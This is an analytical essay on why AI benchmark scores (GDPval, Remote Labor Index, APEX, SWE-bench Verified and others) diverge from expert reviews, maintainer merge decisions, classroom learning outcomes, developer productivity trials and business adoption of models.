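In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts on GDPval, while no agent passed more than 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Two people who each knew only one of these figures might have disagreed about whether AI would soon take over professional work. The tests differ in type of work, difficulty and standard for success, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

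GDPval has many memos, spreadsheets and slide decks, while the Remote Labor Index has 3D models, architectural plans, animation and audio, and much less writing. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval covers work common to many professions, such as writing and web search. Many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index also require operating specialised graphical software, which the Center for AI Safety considers one of the weakest skills of current agents.

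The freelance projects also take longer. Half of GDPval's open tasks take an expert more than 5 hours, and half of the freelance projects took a person more than 11.5. Models' win rates on GDPval fall as tasks get longer, but length probably explains little of the nearly twentyfold gap between the tests. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but could finish in minutes coding that takes people hours.

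The standard for success can greatly change a score on the same tasks. GPT-5 lost about 60% of its GDPval comparisons, but when Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine the losing work, 71% of their ratings were acceptable or better. GPT-5 matched or beat the expert about 40% of the time, and if all of that work was usable too, it produced something usable about 83% of the time. The Remote Labor Index requires work at least as good as the freelancer's, which is stricter than requiring usable work, but not obviously much stricter than requiring a win or tie on GDPval.

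The kind of work is therefore the most plausible main cause of the gap in 2025. This conclusion comes from ruling out the alternatives, which is weaker evidence than a direct test. A tester could check it by running one system on both sets of tasks and having one panel score all of its work by both standards.

By autumn 2026, a reader could compare one model's scores across several benchmarks. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tasks for AI, publishes several leaderboards in *APEX Benchmarks*. Its APEX-Agents tasks require agents to use office software to do work that would take a person several hours. Mercor has also added new tasks to two older benchmarks, BrowseComp and CharXiv. The table gives Claude Opus 5.5's scores on these tests and on GDPx, the deliberately difficult benchmark by Kan and colleagues.

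| Test | Work | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, original | Answering questions about scientific charts | 96.4% |
| CharXiv, extended by Mercor | The same | 84.7% |
| BrowseComp, original | Finding obscure information online | 88.5% |
| BrowseComp, extended by Mercor | The same | 60.5% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, corporate law, consulting | 73.5% |
| APEX-SWE | Software engineering | 67.6% |
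| APEX-Accounting | Accounting | 61.8% |
| GDPx | Eleven fields, including finance, law and chip design | 12.0 |

Models probably score lower on GDPx than on APEX-Agents because GDPx's tasks are much harder by design. The gap can't be explained by models being good at finance and law but bad at chip design, since nearly every model scored zero on GDPx's finance and law tasks.

The scoring rule may widen such gaps. Suppose an accountant marks a memo against 20 criteria, and a system meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. It earns 95% of the points but meets all 20 criteria on only 36% of the memos. Two testers with the same marks could truthfully publish either figure. A reader comparing two benchmarks first has to check whether each score is the share of points earned or the share of deliverables that meet every criterion.

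The order of the models also seems to change. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads APEX-Agents with 75.5%, but on GDPx it scores 8.2 and ranks seventh of the 13 models in the site's comparison. This is weak evidence that the tests disagree. On APEX-Agents, the two Claude models are 2 points apart, and each score has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. On GDPx, they are 3.8 points apart, and that difference has a standard error of about 3 points if the scores are shares of the 206 tasks and the models' errors are independent.

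The BrowseComp results show larger differences between models. On the original questions, the five models on Mercor's leaderboard score between 83.3% and 89.4%. On the extended version, they range from 47.2% to 73.0%. Sonnet 5.5 loses 13.6 points and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash loses 37.6. Developers may have prepared some models better for the old questions, or the new questions may be harder and so spread the scores out. Either way, a firm comparing Sonnet and DeepSeek on the original questions would have seen almost no difference.

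### The Remote Labor Index's rise to 15.8%

Within eight months of the index's release, the best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2%, and the Center for AI Safety later published scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

Part of the increase may have come from better working conditions. The center's team ran the three newer models in commercial coding agents and let them control a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Each project could take up to 24 hours, with a powerful graphics processor if necessary. The team also added a second agent, a critic, that inspected the work and sent it back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The critic restores some of the revision that tests usually leave out, but it can't provide facts that only the client knows.

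The rise from 4.2% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better conditions, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 is fairer because both ran under the new arrangements. Fable 5 passed 38 of the 240 projects and Opus 4.8 passed 20, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. But Fable 5 still had a larger budget, $150 per project compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, because it costs more to run.

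The higher score is the relevant one for a firm that would use all these aids. The earlier scores described systems that had fewer tools and less time, so calling them wrong would be misleading. But if better conditions alone could have raised the 2.5% figure, a reader who took it as a measure of what AI could do with freelance work in general would have underestimated AI.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

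A panel judges work when the system hands it over, which may be long before anyone knows whether the work was any good. In one study, experts read proposals for research on language models, some written by people and some by an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and preferred the agent's. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 proposals by the agent and 19 by people, then asked for a second verdict once the work was done. They gave each researcher a random proposal from topics the researcher had chosen.

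The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. Fifty-eight reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas had come from, then scored the results. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10 before and after the projects.

| Quality | Model's ideas, before | People's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after | People's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
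| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.91 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.83 | 4.13 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 4.60 | 3.41 | 3.97 |

Scores fell far more for the model's ideas than for the people's, and the difference was statistically significant for all four qualities. The effectiveness scores given before the projects were the experts' predictions, which were too high for the model's ideas but almost exactly right on average for the people's. A panel that judges human work accurately can therefore still misjudge a model's.

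It is less certain whether people's ideas were better. They scored higher on average after the projects, but when each idea was given one average score, the difference wasn't significant for any quality. It became significant for most qualities when Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, but this overstates the evidence because each project received four or five of those reviews. The model was also old by 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The finding that first impressions predicted results poorly may still apply. The correlations between scores before and after the projects were mostly weak, and the correlation for excitement about the model's ideas was moderately negative.

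### Code that passes its tests

Software is an unusually good field for comparing a quick verdict with a realistic one. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from public software projects, a program tests whether a model's code change solves the problem. In a real project, a maintainer reads the proposed change, called a pull request, and decides whether to merge it into the code.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with its staff's reviews in *Research Update* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time on 18 tasks from two large projects. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed. None was ready to merge, usually because the agent hadn't written enough tests or documentation. The staff estimated that the four that had passed would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix.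 The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task, so even work that isn't ready to merge may save time.

The sample was small, the projects had very high standards, and the reviewers didn't maintain them. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a stronger study. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%.

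On average, the adjusted merge rates were 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, while the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The 68% baseline used for the adjustment comes from only 47 human changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The adjusted gap could therefore be as small as 16 points or as large as 30.

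Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but equally good solution. METR looked for such mistakes in a small sample, and only one of the 27 problems had a valid change that failed its tests. The tests might also understate what the models can do because the models had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review.

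METR suspects that similar lessons apply to GDPval-AA. They may, but the study supports a narrower conclusion, that much of the gap arose because the tests missed faults an expert could see. The maintainers saw the same changes that the tests had checked, and rejected some for poor style or for breaking other code. A panel of experts would have caught many of these faults, so the study is a better argument for using panels than for distrusting them. It doesn't show what happened to code after a maintainer accepted it.

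METR's more recent results also suggest that success on tasks a program can check does not reliably predict success on work that people have to judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of publicly available models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving quickly on checkable tasks. But when the models designed AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two kinds of task are too few to show how well models do on judgement in general.

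### Whether better tools make people faster

A firm may care more about whether its developers get more done than about whether a maintainer accepts a piece of code. METR measured this in a randomised trial with experienced developers in the first half of 2025. Using AI made them take about 20% longer. Most people would have expected the opposite from benchmark scores, because the best models could already solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified's problems by themselves.

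This result is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models seem to speed developers up. It is hard to tell by how much, because the trial no longer works well. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial therefore likely missed those who expected AI to help them most, which makes the measured benefit too small. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also changed who took part. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task.

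Measuring real work directly does not guarantee a better answer. As AI becomes more popular, fewer people may be willing to work without it for a trial, a problem that benchmarks do not have. Those who remain may not represent the group the researcher wants to describe, just as benchmark tasks may not represent real work.

### Lessons that experts admire and lessons that teach

Researchers can compare ratings of a lesson with how much the pupils learned. Hardy and Kim (2026) did this in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, using transcripts of American primary-school mathematics lessons. Sixteen language models rated seven aspects of the teaching. Trained observers had rated the same lessons from video, and the researchers also had estimates of how much each teacher had raised test results over the year, adjusted for factors such as pupils' earlier achievement.

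The models here were judges rather than teachers, and their ratings agreed more with one another's than with the expert observers'. Models that agreed more with the experts were not correspondingly better at identifying the classes that learned more, and many of their ratings were negatively related to learning. Combining the models' votes made this worse. A tester who chose a model judge because it agreed with experts might therefore get no closer to measuring what a school wants, which is for children to learn.

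Two features of the study probably weakened the relationship with learning. The models read transcripts, so they couldn't see a diagram on the board or a pupil who had stopped listening. And one lesson is a poor sample of a year's teaching, so any judge's scores would probably correlate weakly with learning. But such noise doesn't easily explain negative correlations. Hardy and Kim also found that the choice of model and prompt accounted for only about 15% of the error. Most of the error was common to the models, so switching to another model would probably not have solved the problem.

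### Benchmark gains and business use

Some evidence also links benchmark scores to real work. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar find that businesses' use of OpenAI's most capable reasoning models grew faster where GDPval scores had improved more. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34, across 19 kinds of department, between how much GPT-5.6 had improved on GDPval and how fast the share of requests going to the most capable models had grown.

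This is useful evidence because the users were doing their own jobs. They had vague instructions, missing files and colleagues to satisfy, and they could have kept using a weaker model. If GDPval measured only skill at GDPval, there would be no obvious reason for gains on it to match the choices of people in sales or engineering departments.

But the correlation of 0.34 is small and comes from only 19 departments. Differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variance in growth. If the departments were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship at all. The relationship could also be strong, because errors in measuring the gains weaken the observed correlation. For instance, if half of the variance in the measured gains were noise, an observed correlation of 0.34 would correspond to a correlation of 0.34/√0.5,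 or about 0.48, with the true gains.

Even a strong correlation could have several causes. OpenAI may have improved its models most at the work customers were already starting to give them. Departments with technically skilled staff may try new models sooner and also do the kind of work at which models improve fastest. Mokski and Sarkar themselves say that benchmarks don't capture everything that influences use.

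Heavier use doesn't always mean better work either. An accountant who has to ask three times for a usable memo sends more requests than one who gets it on the first try. In the US Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI use is growing rapidly but that its effects on national productivity still appear small. This is weak evidence against the models' abilities, since most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but it shows that growth in use can't replace a measure of results.

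A tax firm could get more direct evidence from its own cases. It could decide at random which new cases its accountants handle with AI, then record how long each case takes, how much of the first draft is kept and whether the tax authority later challenges the return. Some accountants might refuse to give up AI for half of their cases, as developers in METR's study did, and the firm would have to count those refusals before trusting the comparison.
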